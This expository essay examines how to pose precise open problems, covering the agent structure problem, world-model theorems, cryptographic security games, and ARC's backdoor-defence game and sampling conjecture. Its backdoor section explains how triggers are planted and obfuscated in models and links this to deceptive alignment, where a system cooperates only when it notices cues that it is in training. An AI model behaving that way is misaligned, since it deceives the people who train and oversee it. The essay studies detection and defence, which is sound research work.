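The same choice arises in a problem from alignment theory. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. *Agent structure problem* outlines the later history of this question. Agent-like behaviour here means reliably steering the world towards particular outcomes, and agent-like architecture means having parts such as a model of the world and a procedure that uses it to choose actions. Many arguments about dangerous AI depend on the assumption that a capable system would have such parts, and a theorem could show when that assumption is justified.

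The naive statement "every system that behaves like an agent has the structure of an agent" is false because of lookup tables. For any agent that runs for a limited time, there is a table that lists every sequence of observations the agent could receive and the action it would take after each one. A system that looks up its actions in this table behaves identically to the agent but does no planning.

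One repair is to look for the agent in the table's history as well as its contents. Someone had to fill in the entries, as Block's programmers did, and perhaps only an agent could have done so. Garrabrant's longer version of the conjecture therefore allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process drew attention to it. But this makes the claim easier to satisfy in trivial ways. If "search" and "world model" are broad enough to include evolution, almost any well-adapted animal has an agent somewhere in its past. And if "agent-like behaviour" means behaviour that only an agent can produce, the claim is true by definition.

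Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) keeps the search inside the program and limits description length. A "policy", meaning any system that might or might not be an agent, receives one bit of observation at each step and outputs one bit of action. Altair's proposal runs every policy in every environment in some varied collection and then keeps those that

- perform to within a margin δ of the ideal after t steps;
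- have a description of at most n bits.

The hope is that the surviving policies must have a high degree of agent structure, on a scale from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent, and that the minimum degree rises as the test gets longer and the margin shrinks. Altair says this is not yet a conjecture because most of its terms, including the degree of structure, are undefined.

The length limit works because a table needs a row for every sequence of observations. For t steps that comes to 2^(t+1) − 2 rows. Counting one bit per row, this is how long a complete table can survive under different limits:

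| Limit on description length | Longest test a complete table can cover |
|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 8 steps |
| 10,000 bits | 12 steps |
| 10¹² bits | 38 steps |
| 10²⁰⁰ bits | 663 steps |

A size limit that is too loose for the length of the test doesn't rule out a lookup table. With a limit of 10¹² bits and a test of 30 steps, for example, a table with perfect performance fits within the limit, so the hoped-for theorem is false. Lengthening the test easily fixes this, because each additional step doubles the table. A poser who isn't sure how large an agent needs to be can therefore set a generous limit and run a longer test.

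A limit that is too tight is worse than one that is too loose. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* points out that a ten-line program can only do so much. If no policy within the limit performs well, the claim that every such policy that does is an agent is vacuously true and teaches nothing. Altair therefore requires n to be at least the length of an actual agent. That is sensible, but it means the poser needs to know roughly how long an agent's description is before having a definition of an agent.

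Shortness also doesn't make something an agent. If the environments are all mazes without loops and the goal is to reach the end, the short rule "stay against the left wall" always succeeds. This is why Altair wants varied environments. A commenter on John Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) offers a harder case, a virus that steers a large human population into coughing. Its genome can fit in a few kilobytes. One could answer that evolution is the agent, but that goes back to looking for an agent in the causal history.

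Another way to exclude lookup tables is to keep adding environments, since a fixed table has no rows for situations its maker never considered, while an agent might still cope with them. This replaces the size limit with a requirement that the solution be general.

### What a general agent must contain

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem of roughly this kind, but only for one part of an agent, the world model. Leaving that term undefined is risky because people use it for video generators, learned simulators and several other things (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). Richens and colleagues define it narrowly, as an estimate, with bounded error, of the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′.

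The "good regulator theorem" of 1970 shows why the definition matters. Richens and colleagues point out that it proves only that, under strong assumptions, the controller's policy is deterministic, so a controller that takes the same action in every state would count as a "model". The theorem is famous for supposedly proving that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it.

Their own theorem has conditions on both the environment and the agent. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities don't change over time, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the full state, acts without randomness, and accepts goals as instructions. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as "reach the door, then push it", or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must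 be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then anyone who can query the agent can estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof works by giving the agent a choice. Suppose a door opens on 30% of pushes. The agent can move left first and succeed if the door opens on at most k of the next 100 pushes, or move right first and succeed if it opens more than k times. A competent agent picks the more likely outcome, so it goes right when k is small and left when k is large. It switches at about k = 30, so we can infer the 30% from its choices without looking inside the agent or pushing the door.

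With δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error for a probability of 0.5 is at most about 0.075. For a one-in-a-million event, the bound is about 0.00015, roughly 150 times the event's probability. An agent can therefore satisfy the conditions while knowing almost nothing about rare events.

The theorem's conditions exclude agents with only one fixed goal. They also exclude environments where something can break for good, because every state must be reachable from every other. Richens and colleagues prove that the result fails for agents whose goals concern only the next step, because such an agent can be optimal without revealing anything about the probabilities. In their experiments, on an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The probability estimates were still accurate on average, and improved with longer goals at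 about the rate the theorem gives.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removed two of the conditions. The agent may now see only part of the state, and it may act randomly, provided δ is below one half. The limit on δ is needed because an agent that flips a coin at every such choice can do half as well as the best one without knowing anything. Cifuentes also simplified the goals. Written out in full, the door question with 100 pushes lists all 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of openings and failures. Cifuentes's version offers two sequences, such as "the door opens 3 times running" or "it fails to open 10 times running". For deterministic agents, this also makes the error shrink faster, in proportion to (log n)/n.

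Oddly, the extension to partial observation implies that an optimal agent has to know the hidden probabilities even if every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes explains that this happens because the goals refer to the hidden states. The agent makes one informed choice at the start, then moves at random until it succeeds, perhaps without realizing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent can see, it would not always need the hidden probabilities. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false.

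A more basic objection is that the theorem doesn't exclude lookup tables. It applies to any architecture, and the procedure for extracting the model uses only the agent's choices of action. A table with the right choices therefore "contains a world model" in the theorem's sense, just as a planner does. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem is informative about what a general agent must know, but settling Garrabrant's question would also require a condition that separates planners from tables. A length limit is still the natural candidate, because a table for all these goals would be enormous, but nobody has proved that the remaining short policies are planners.

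### The Hutter Prize

The Hutter Prize, which Marcus Hutter launched in 2006, scores entries by size, so it doesn't need to set a size limit. Entrants compress a fixed file, the first billion bytes of an old copy of English Wikipedia, and the smallest total size of compressed file plus decompressor wins. Hutter argues that a program has to predict text well to compress it well, and that this takes something like intelligence.

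The decompressor counts towards the total size, because otherwise an entrant could put the whole billion bytes inside it and submit an empty archive. The rule also covers knowledge acquired elsewhere, such as a trained language model. A model with 70 billion parameters may predict Wikipedia very well, but at two bytes per parameter it is 140 times the size of the file. Contests that let entrants supply data files, as ARC's 2026 contest did, face the same problem, since entrants could store the answers in those files.

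The rules also cap computation, at about 50 hours on a single processor core, with less than 10 gigabytes of memory and 100 gigabytes of disk. Judging entries by size alone would favour short but extremely slow programs, such as one that trains a huge neural network on the text while decompressing it, without storing any of the network's parameters. The cap keeps entries practical for the organisers to run, but it also excludes some methods that may predict text better.

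In September 2024 Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set a record of 110,793,128 bytes, about 11% of the original. A new entry has to improve on the record by at least 1% to win money from the 500,000-euro fund. Because everyone has the same file, entrants can tune their programs to its peculiarities, and a 1% gain may come from that tuning rather than from better prediction of English. To reward only better prediction, the contest could score programs on text that nobody had seen when the programs were submitted.

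## Cryptographic definitions and attacks prepared in advance

A size limit counts what a solver stores but not the work that went into it. Cryptographers have to worry about both, because an attacker may prepare for years and will use any shortcut that a definition of security leaves open. They usually write the definition as a game between a challenger, who runs the system, and an attacker. The rules fix who chooses what and in which order, what the attacker may see, how much computation it may use, and what counts as winning. A simple game for encryption has four moves:

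1. The challenger draws a random secret key.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length.
3. The challenger flips a coin, encrypts one of the two messages, and hands over the ciphertext, meaning the encrypted version.
4. The attacker guesses which message it was.

Blind guessing wins half the time, so cryptographers count only the attacker's advantage, the amount by which its chance of winning exceeds one half. The messages must be equally long because a ciphertext usually reveals its message's length, and the attacker could otherwise distinguish a single word from a novel by length alone. The rules don't specify how the attacker works, so a proof of security covers even attacks that nobody has thought of yet, as long as they stay within the limits.

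### Key length and the RSA challenge numbers

An attacker can always try every key. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so designers defeat this attack by making n large. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a US government cipher from the 1970s, has a 56-bit key, which gives about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possible keys. A machine that tried a billion keys a second would try them all in about 2.3 years. With a 128-bit key, it would need about 10²² years.

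Theorists leave n unspecified and call it the security parameter. They define a system as secure if, for every polynomial-time attacker and every fixed power k, the attacker's advantage is below 1/n^k once n is large enough. Like any asymptotic bound, this guarantees nothing at a particular n. Designers of practical systems therefore speak of b-bit security, meaning that no attack is likely to succeed in fewer than about 2^b steps.

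A long key only protects against attacks that try every key. In 2026 Anthropic described an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a new digital signature standard. An Anthropic researcher had developed the attack with the model Mythos Preview, and it halves HAWK's effective key size. Halving the key size reduces the work to its square root, so a task of 2¹²⁸ steps would take 2⁶⁴.

RSA is a widely used system for encryption and signatures. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes, and anyone who factors the product gets the private key, so a key of fixed size becomes less secure as people get better at factoring. The company behind RSA published a list of such products, the RSA challenge numbers, so that everyone could see which sizes people could factor.

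The record stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when it was broken twice in 16 days (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). On 3 September, Eric Lu announced the factors of the 862-bit, 260-digit RSA-260, according to *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026). On 19 September, Stephen Weis factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with the help of Anthropic's model Claude and posted the two factors in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (one GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year), according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026).

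*Is RSA broken?* (2026), a monitoring site, attributes the new records to faster engineering rather than new mathematics. Someone who had posed "factor an 896-bit number" in 2020, hoping for a new factoring method, would have received a well-tuned version of the old one. The site also extrapolates that factoring a 2,048-bit number, the usual size today, would be about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times harder than factoring RSA-896 and would take roughly a trillion GPU-years. A poser who has to choose a size can follow the RSA list and publish a series of increasing sizes, so that larger numbers remain open after solvers factor the smaller ones.

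### Hellman's tables and salts

An attacker who expects to meet many DES keys over the years could prepare by encrypting a fixed message under all N = 2⁵⁶ keys and storing the results, but that table would fill about 500 petabytes. *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* (Hellman, 1980) gives a method that uses less memory but takes longer per key. After N steps of preparation, the method recovers each key in about N^(2/3) steps, with a memory of about N^(2/3) entries.

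| Method | Preparation | Memory | Work per key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | none | almost none | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ steps |
| Full table | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ steps | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ entries | one lookup |
| Hellman's method | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ steps | 1.7 × 10¹¹ entries | 1.7 × 10¹¹ steps |

The method builds long chains of keys and stores only the two ends of each chain. To get the next key in a chain, it encrypts the fixed message under the current key and cuts the ciphertext down to 56 bits. The steps for DES, given below, use 416,000 (the cube root of N) as the basic quantity.

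1. Start from a random key, apply the function 416,000 times, and store only the first and last keys of the chain.
2. Make 416,000 such chains to fill one table.
3. Build 416,000 tables, each with a different way of cutting down the ciphertext. One giant table would waste effort, because two chains that meet stay together from then on.
4. To attack, obtain the fixed message encrypted under the unknown key and cut the ciphertext down. Keep applying the function until the result matches the stored end of some chain.
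5. Recompute that chain from its start. The key just before the point where the attack joined the chain is probably the unknown key. If not, carry on with the next table.

At a billion steps a second, the attack takes about three minutes per key. The chain ends fit in about 2.4 terabytes. The attack misses some keys because the chains overlap and leave gaps. Hellman estimated that each DES solution would cost between $1 and $100.

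With Hellman's tables, finding the first key takes longer than exhaustive search would. The method is still worthwhile because, as Corrigan-Gibbs (2020) explains in the lecture notes *Preprocessing Attacks*, the attacker wants to decrypt many ciphertexts. Finding a thousand keys would take about 2,300 years by exhaustive search, but 2.3 years of preparation and two more days with the tables.

The challenger can't prevent this attack by drawing the key at random after the tables are finished, because the tables cover nearly every key. The attack relies on the cipher and the message, which never change. A poser who draws instances at random after solvers have prepared should therefore check whether one preparation could work for every instance.

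A salt makes attacks on stored passwords harder to prepare in advance by varying the function under attack. Websites should store each password only as a hash, the output of a function that turns any input into a short string and is hard to reverse. Without a salt, a thief could prepare Hellman tables for the hash function once and use them on every stolen password file. The salt is a random string that the site draws for each user, hashes together with the password, and stores openly beside the hash. Each salt value in effect creates a new hash function, which needs its own tables. Covering every value of a 12-bit salt multiplies the preparation by 4,096, and a 128-bit salt multiplies it by 3.4 × 10³⁸. ARC's random context, drawn after the advice is fixed, similarly limits what can be prepared in advance, as do hidden test questions in a benchmark.

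A salt only protects against work done before the thief sees it. With the stolen file, the thief can read the salt and try all 209 billion passwords of eight lower-case letters in about three and a half minutes, again at a billion guesses a second.

The best method for factoring the numbers in RSA keys has stages that several numbers can share, even though each key's different number might seem to act as a salt. Bernstein and Lange (2014), in *Batch NFS*, calculated that attacking many keys together lowers the resources needed per key from about L^1.976 to L^1.704, where L is a quantity that grows with key length faster than any polynomial. Google DeepMind has since modelled a version for 1,024-bit keys, which Antipov (2026) describes in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*. The preparation takes about the same resources as breaking one key, and each further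 key then takes about one-thirtieth as much, so breaking 100 keys would take little more than breaking four does now. Nobody has implemented the method, and keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*.

### Programs that exist but that nobody can write

A good hash function should make it infeasible to find a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash. This requirement is hard to turn into a definition. The hash function SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, and there are 2²⁵⁷ strings of 257 bits, so at least two of those strings collide. A program that prints the two strings needs about 65 bytes of data and finishes at once. The statement "No fast program outputs a collision for SHA-256" is therefore false, whether or not anyone can find the program.

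Rogaway (2006) discusses this puzzle in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*. Cryptographers mean that no human being knows such a program, as the blog post *A footnote on collision-resistance* puts it, and mathematical notation has no symbol for that. The error is the same as with the program "print 0.42" for the average of one fixed function.

The usual fix replaces the hash function with a large family of functions, one for each value of a key. In lecture slides, Bellare writes the definition as a game in which the challenger draws a random key K and shows it to the attacker, who wins by naming two different valid inputs with the same hash under K. The challenger draws the key only after the attacker's program is fixed, so a collision stored in the program is almost certainly for the wrong key. If keys have 128 bits and each stored collision works for only one key, a program would need about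 3.4 × 10³² collisions to win one game in a million.

A random key doesn't make a bad hash function secure. One example in Bellare's slides divides x by K and outputs the remainder. For every key K, x and x + K collide, so the attacker wins immediately. Someone posing an open problem would want the game to work this way, because it defeats answers stored in advance but still allows attacks based on a real weakness.

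The textbook definition of collision resistance assumes a hash function with a key, but SHA-256 and related functions have none. Pomcor's *Mapping a Formal Definition of Collision Resistance to Existing Implementations* adds that the definition lets the key grow with the security parameter, so the function has to accept keys of unlimited length, which no real implementation can do.

Rogaway's own repair keeps the hash function unchanged and changes the theorems about it. A conventional theorem says that if a hash function is collision-resistant, then some protocol is secure. Rogaway instead asks for an explicit procedure that turns any attack on the protocol into a collision. Suppose a signature scheme signs only the hash of each document, and an attacker reuses a signature by finding a second document with the same hash. The two documents are a collision, so anyone who can carry out the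 attack can also produce one. The existence of a 65-byte program that prints a collision doesn't matter, because the theorem doesn't assume that no such program exists.

Keyed families give the poser a precise statement about a family of functions, but not about the particular function people use. Explicit reductions apply to that function, but their last step, "and nobody knows a collision", remains an informal claim about people. Someone who poses a problem about randomly drawn networks can use the keyed-family approach and state the problem for the whole family. With only one trained network to study, a poser can't exclude a stored answer by definition, so it is probably best to follow Rogaway's example and ask for an explicit method and an account of how the solver found it.

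The same gap affects claims about b-bit security. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, examined four systems that cryptographers commonly credit with 128-bit security, including the cipher AES-128 and RSA with 3,072-bit keys. The standard definition requires that no attack algorithm succeed with high probability in time 2¹²⁸. Bernstein and Lange give overwhelming evidence that much faster algorithms exist for all four systems. They add that these attacks are unrealistic and endanger nobody, because finding the algorithms would take far too long. The definition doesn't count that time. For example, Hellman's formula with N = 2¹²⁸ gives an attack that takes about 2⁸⁵ steps, after 2¹²⁸ steps of preparation.

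Cryptographers disagree about whether to let attacks use information prepared in advance without counting the time spent preparing it. Koblitz and Menezes (2013) argue in *Another look at non-uniformity* that this is unnatural and undesirable in security proofs meant for practical use. A problem statement could exclude it by requiring a short program and counting the time spent both preparing and running it. The length limit would exclude Hellman's tables but not a 65-byte collision, so a problem about a fixed hash function would still need one of the other two repairs.

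### Ruling out trivial wins

A definition can also fail because its rules let the attacker win without breaking the scheme. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Real attackers can sometimes get a server to decrypt messages for them, so the strongest common definition, security against chosen-ciphertext attack, lets the attacker request decryptions. If the attacker could request the decryption of the challenge, the ciphertext whose contents it has to identify, it would win every time and no encryption scheme could meet the definition. The rules therefore forbid that one request.

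A scheme should fail the definition if an attacker can change the challenge slightly, ask for the decryption of the changed version, and work out the original from the reply. A broader ban, under which the challenger refuses all requests after handing over the challenge, would be easier to state but would miss this attack.

Even the narrow ban can be worded in several ways. It can apply throughout the game or only after the attacker has received the challenge. The rules can count a forbidden request as a loss, or consider only attackers that never make one. Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz (2009) showed in *Subtleties in the Definition of IND-CCA* that for public-key encryption the resulting definitions are not all equivalent.

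An attacker can accidentally break the ban on decrypting the challenge by making a request before the challenge exists. Suppose it encrypts "yes", asks for the decryption of the result, and later submits "yes" and "no" as its two messages. The challenge might happen to be the same ciphertext, so the attacker can't guarantee that it will never make the forbidden request. If the ban covers the whole game and the definition considers only attackers that never break it, the definition excludes this attacker, along with any weakness that only such attackers can exploit. For key encapsulation, where the system encrypts a random key and the attacker supplies no messages, Bellare and colleagues found that all four versions agree.

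Someone who bans sampling faces a similar choice. If the ban covered every method that runs f on a random input, it would exclude a method that deduces its estimate from the structure of f and then runs f on one random input to catch programming errors.

### Assumptions that a challenge can refute

Most security proofs rest on an unproved assumption, such as that factoring is hard. *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (Naor, 2003) proposed classifying assumptions by how hard it would be to refute them through a public competition if they were false. Factoring does well on this test because the organiser only has to multiply two large random primes and publish the product, and a winner only has to publish the primes. Anyone can check Weis's answer for RSA-896 by multiplying two 135-digit numbers. Naor also listed cryptographic tasks that had no good challenge of this kind. He considered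 the design of efficient block ciphers, such as DES, the most outstanding example.

Many conjectures in alignment theory would be hard to refute through a competition. ARC's conjecture about circuits, for example, is true if a suitable verifier exists. Someone could prove it by presenting a verifier and showing that it works, but no competition could show that none exists, because infinitely many verifiers would remain untried after any number of failed entries. Whoever poses the problem can make a refutable claim by naming a particular verifier and offering a prize for a circuit on which it fails, although this tests only that verifier.

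A challenge also tests only the assumption it states. The RSA numbers measure progress on factoring, but an attacker who can choose what a server signs may not need to factor anything. Schneier (2026) notes in *Entries Tagged "RSA"* that in September 2026 researchers forged signatures for a 1,024-bit key using 1,380 core-years of computing (one core-year is one processor core running for a year). The attack uses an idea from 2007 and doesn't reveal the private key. Two of Google DeepMind's AI agents then reduced the computation to 391 core-years, on a simulated signing device. Antipov reports that factoring the same 1,024-bit number would take between 500,000 and a million core-years.

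This attack also depends on preparation. The attacker makes about four billion requests to the signing service before choosing what to forge. Drawing the target message at random afterwards would not prevent the attack, because the preparation concerns the key, which stays the same.

### The backdoor-defence game

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at ARC, 2024) uses the game format for a problem about AI models. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a particular input, called the trigger. In the game, the model is a function that takes n bits and outputs 0 or 1, and both players know which class of functions is allowed.

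1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution over inputs and a function f from the class.
2. A random draw from the distribution fixes the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but may disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from the distribution.
4. The defender receives either f with a fresh random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and must tell which.

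The defender gets a full description of the function. The defender also gets an input, because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 how to plant backdoors that no efficient method can detect from the model alone.

Without the random trigger, the attacker could make the original and the backdoored function interchangeable. The attacker must also choose f before seeing the trigger. For example, in the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input, with all inputs equally likely, an attacker who saw the trigger first could choose an f that outputs 1 only on the trigger and an f* that outputs 1 only on some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 on a random input, along with an unrelated input. No method could distinguish the two cases better than chance, even though at n = 10 the functions differ on only 2 of the 1,024 inputs.

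The same class is easy to defend when the moves are in their proper order. The attacker commits to f before the trigger is chosen, and f then almost always outputs 0 on the trigger. The backdoored function must output 1 there, so the defender only has to check whether the given function outputs 1 on the given input.

For a defender with unlimited time, Christiano and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions from the class can produce every pattern of outputs. The defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is 1 minus a quantity proportional to ε times the VC dimension, or one half if that is larger. To achieve this, the defender relearns the function. The defender runs the suspect function on about 1/(5ε) random inputs, few enough that they probably include none where f* differs from f, and uses the results to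 predict what a normal function in the class would output on the given input. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote, and raises the alarm if the vote disagrees with the suspect function's output. With a VC dimension of 100 and ε at one in a million, the defender is guaranteed to win at least 99.8% of games.

Relearning in this way can take exponential time. A defender limited to polynomial time can still protect any class that is efficiently learnable from random examples, and some classes that aren't. But it can't protect the class of all polynomial-size circuits, given two standard cryptographic assumptions. The attacker starts with a circuit whose outputs look random, flips its output on the trigger, and then obfuscates the result, rewriting the circuit so that no efficient method can find the change and the defender does hardly better than guessing.

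Decision trees allow a much simpler defence when all inputs are equally likely. A decision tree reads input bits one at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. A leaf at depth d receives a fraction 2⁻ᵈ of all inputs. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2⁻⁵⁰. A random input ends up deeper than 20 less than once in a thousand times, so the trigger's leaf in f is almost certainly at depth 20 or less. Every input that shares the trigger's leaf in both trees gets different answers from f and f*. If the trigger's leaves are at depth a in f and depth b in f*, these inputs make up at least a fraction 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of all inputs. That fraction can be at most ε, so a + b must be at least 50, and b must be at least 30 when a is at most 20. The defender therefore raises the alarm if the input's leaf is deeper than 20.

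This defence evaluates the tree only once. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic because it uses how the tree reached its answer. An analogous check fails for logical formulas, which combine input bits through gates such as AND and OR. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that differs from the original on a single input. But each of its gates receives every combination of inputs at least one time in eight, so the trigger doesn't produce an unusual combination at any gate.

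Christiano and colleagues left open whether any natural class is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, and suggested shallow circuits as a candidate. In concurrent work, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues used a different winning condition. Their defender can only query the model, and has to produce an answer that is accurate on average instead of detecting a backdoor. They found efficient methods for functions that are close to linear or polynomial.

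The ARC game is meant as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves cooperatively when it notices cues that it is in training and uncooperatively otherwise. The analogy is imperfect because the game's trigger is random, whereas nothing forces a deceptive system to misbehave on a randomly chosen input. Christiano and colleagues suspect that relearning wins the game partly by exploiting this condition. They also find relearning unsatisfying because a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive system in the first place. By that standard, relearning is close to a trivial solution to their own problem. They have more hope for mechanistic defences and for versions of the game in which the defender also learns how the function was made. In the obfuscated circuit, for example, the defender could easily find the trigger given the key from which the attacker built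 the original.

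## Stopping advice from stating the answer

The key to an obfuscated circuit is useful advice because it is a short string that makes a seemingly hopeless problem easy. But a problem statement that allows advice has to prevent the advice from containing the answer. ARC ran into this difficulty in 2025 with its matching sampling principle, the conjecture that, given the right advice, an algorithm that reasons from structure can estimate anything sampling can, at least as well and in the same time.

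### The first version of the principle

The principle uses five symbols:

- M is an architecture, the general design of a network.
- θ (theta) stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training sets. M_θ is the finished network, a function that turns an n-bit input x into a number.
- π is the explanation, a string of advice about M_θ. It has nothing to do with 3.14.
- ε is the tolerance.
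- G is the estimator. It receives θ, π and ε and estimates E_x[M_θ(x)], the average output over all inputs.

In its first version, the principle is that for every M there is a G such that, for every θ, there is a π no longer than a constant multiple of θ such that, for every ε > 0:

1. G runs in at most a constant multiple of Time(M_θ)/ε²;
2. (G(θ, π, ε) − E_x[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var_x[M_θ(x)];
3. G is mechanistic.

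The time and error limits are those of a sampler that runs the network 1/ε² times.

The principle requires G only to match sampling, because some networks have little structure to exploit. Suppose the average depends on 1,024 effectively random outputs, and G has time to compute 512 of them. If G counts each of the others as one half, its expected squared error is about 0.00012, compared with 0.00049 for sampling. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

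ARC limits the length of π partly because it wants to build the explanation alongside the network during training. It also argues that it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to have far more structure than its size.

The flaw is that π comes after θ, so π can contain the average. Such a π meets the time and error limits at every tolerance.

### Asking a random question afterwards

ARC's repair is based on the idea that understanding a network should make it possible to answer many questions about it, provided the questions aren't chosen to be difficult. The network therefore gets a second input, the context c. Someone first chooses θ and writes π. Then c is drawn at random, and G has to estimate the average over x for that c. For a language model, c could be the first half of a prompt and x the second half, so G would estimate how often the model misbehaves after a given opening.

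The error limit now applies on average over contexts:

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

One stored average is no longer enough, so the writer of π would need a table with an answer for every context. If each answer takes 16 bits and the context has k bits, the table takes 16 × 2ᵏ bits. Suppose π may have 100,000 bits:

| Context length k | Number of contexts | Size of the table | Fits in π? |
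|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 16,384 bits | yes |
| 12 | 4,096 | 65,536 bits | yes |
| 13 | 8,192 | 131,072 bits | no |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.8 × 10¹³ bits | no |

A partial table doesn't help much at k = 40. It has room for 6,250 answers, so the random context would be in it about once in 176 million draws.

A long context helps only if the averages differ between contexts. If the network ignores c, one stored number is still the answer to every question. If it uses only the first ten bits of c, a 40-bit context gives no more protection than a ten-bit one. Weak dependence on c is also a problem. Suppose the averages vary between contexts with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the variance within each context is about 0.25. Storing only the overall average gives a squared error of 0.0001, which is within the limit until G's time allowance exceeds 2,500 runs.

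A short rule may also predict the averages without explaining the network. Someone could compute the averages for a million contexts, fit a small statistical model to them, and put that model in π. The model would be far smaller than a full table and might be accurate enough when the permitted error is large. The repair therefore works when the contexts greatly outnumber the answers that fit in π, the averages vary by more than the permitted error, and nobody can predict them to within that error from a short summary of past answers. The first condition is easy to check, but the last may be as hard to establish as the original conjecture.

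ARC requires accuracy only on average over contexts, because accuracy for every context would be too strong a requirement. The network might treat c as a computer program and run it on x. Since π can't depend on c, G would then have to estimate the average output of an arbitrary program without advice.

The repair is strongest when all the weights belong to the context c, as in the random networks that Wu and colleagues studied. There θ is empty, so π has nothing to describe. ARC has also studied a two-layer network in which the first layer's weights are random and belong to c, while the second layer's weights belong to θ and can take any values. Here π can describe the second layer, but it can't contain the answer because the first layer is drawn after π is written. As of 2025, ARC had made substantial progress on this case but had not solved it.

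### Limiting the cost of finding the explanation

The repaired principle still allows a π that took a thousand years to find. ARC admits that this makes the principle not very useful on its face, and offers a second version, called "train and explain", which adds two algorithms. The training algorithm T turns a random seed s into parameters θ. The explaining algorithm E turns the same seed into an explanation π, and may take at most a constant multiple of T's running time. G must be accurate on average over both seeds and contexts. If E takes as long as T, producing the explanation doubles the total running time, which ARC considers worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe.

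Giving E the seed lets it replay the training and note each piece of structure as it appears, which matters because the finished parameters might hide that structure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by an ARC researcher, points out that if someone obfuscated a network's weights, analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case. Wu and colleagues therefore state the conjecture for estimators that receive the training history. They call it bold because it would imply that someone could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules and the strengths and weaknesses of the networks' strategies.

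The random context is still necessary when E's running time is limited. If training takes as long as a billion runs of the network, E can spend that time running the network on a billion random inputs and put the average output in π. For a 0-or-1 output, the typical error is at most 0.000016. G can then copy the estimate from π, though it would have taken G far too long to compute.

The context can be left out only when training takes very little computation. For random networks, T only draws the weights, so E has no time to compute anything interesting. ARC notes that this case also fits the second version with no context.

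### Why ARC doesn't require explanations to be checkable

In both versions, G may trust π without checking it. ARC allows this for two reasons. A solution to the train-and-explain version is already guaranteed to be accurate on average over training runs, so it doesn't need a separate guarantee for each explanation. Also, some facts about a network have no short proof.

Suppose T generates a million random functions of ten bits and keeps the one with the highest average. A random function's average is typically within about 0.016 of 0.5, but the highest of a million is likely to be near 0.576. E observes the search and can report that the function is unusual. G can't confirm this without running the function on most of its 1,024 inputs. If G has time for only 100 runs and doesn't use the report, it will count the other 924 outputs as one half each. Its squared error will then be about 0.0047,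 compared with 0.0024 for sampling, so G has to rely on the report to do as well as sampling.

But "this function's average is 0.576" is the kind of advice that the repair was supposed to exclude. ARC acknowledges that this is in tension with its view that π should describe only structure. Its refined rule is that π should leave out accidental randomness but include anything odd that results from training. No formal condition enforces this rule. The random context provides some protection, because knowing one average doesn't answer questions about a trillion others.

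Because someone can pick an extreme function, checkable advice would also need a longer time limit. If θ has |θ| bits, someone can pick the most extreme of 2^|θ| random functions, whose squared distance from 0.5 is roughly |θ| times the usual value. To match sampling without trusting a claim that the function is extreme, G needs about |θ| times as many runs. A network that takes a billion bits to describe would therefore need about a billion times the original limit.

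ARC has also sketched a kind of advice that G could check, in which π is a shorter program that quickly rebuilds θ. G runs the program, confirms that the result is θ, and then applies an estimator designed for networks that can't be compressed further. A bare average would fail the check, because nobody can rebuild a network from its average. ARC doesn't know whether E could find such a program during training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* still describes compression as a best guess about how to communicate structure, and says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

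### What "mechanistic" is meant to exclude

Only the third condition, that G be mechanistic, excludes sampling, and ARC still has no formal definition of the word.

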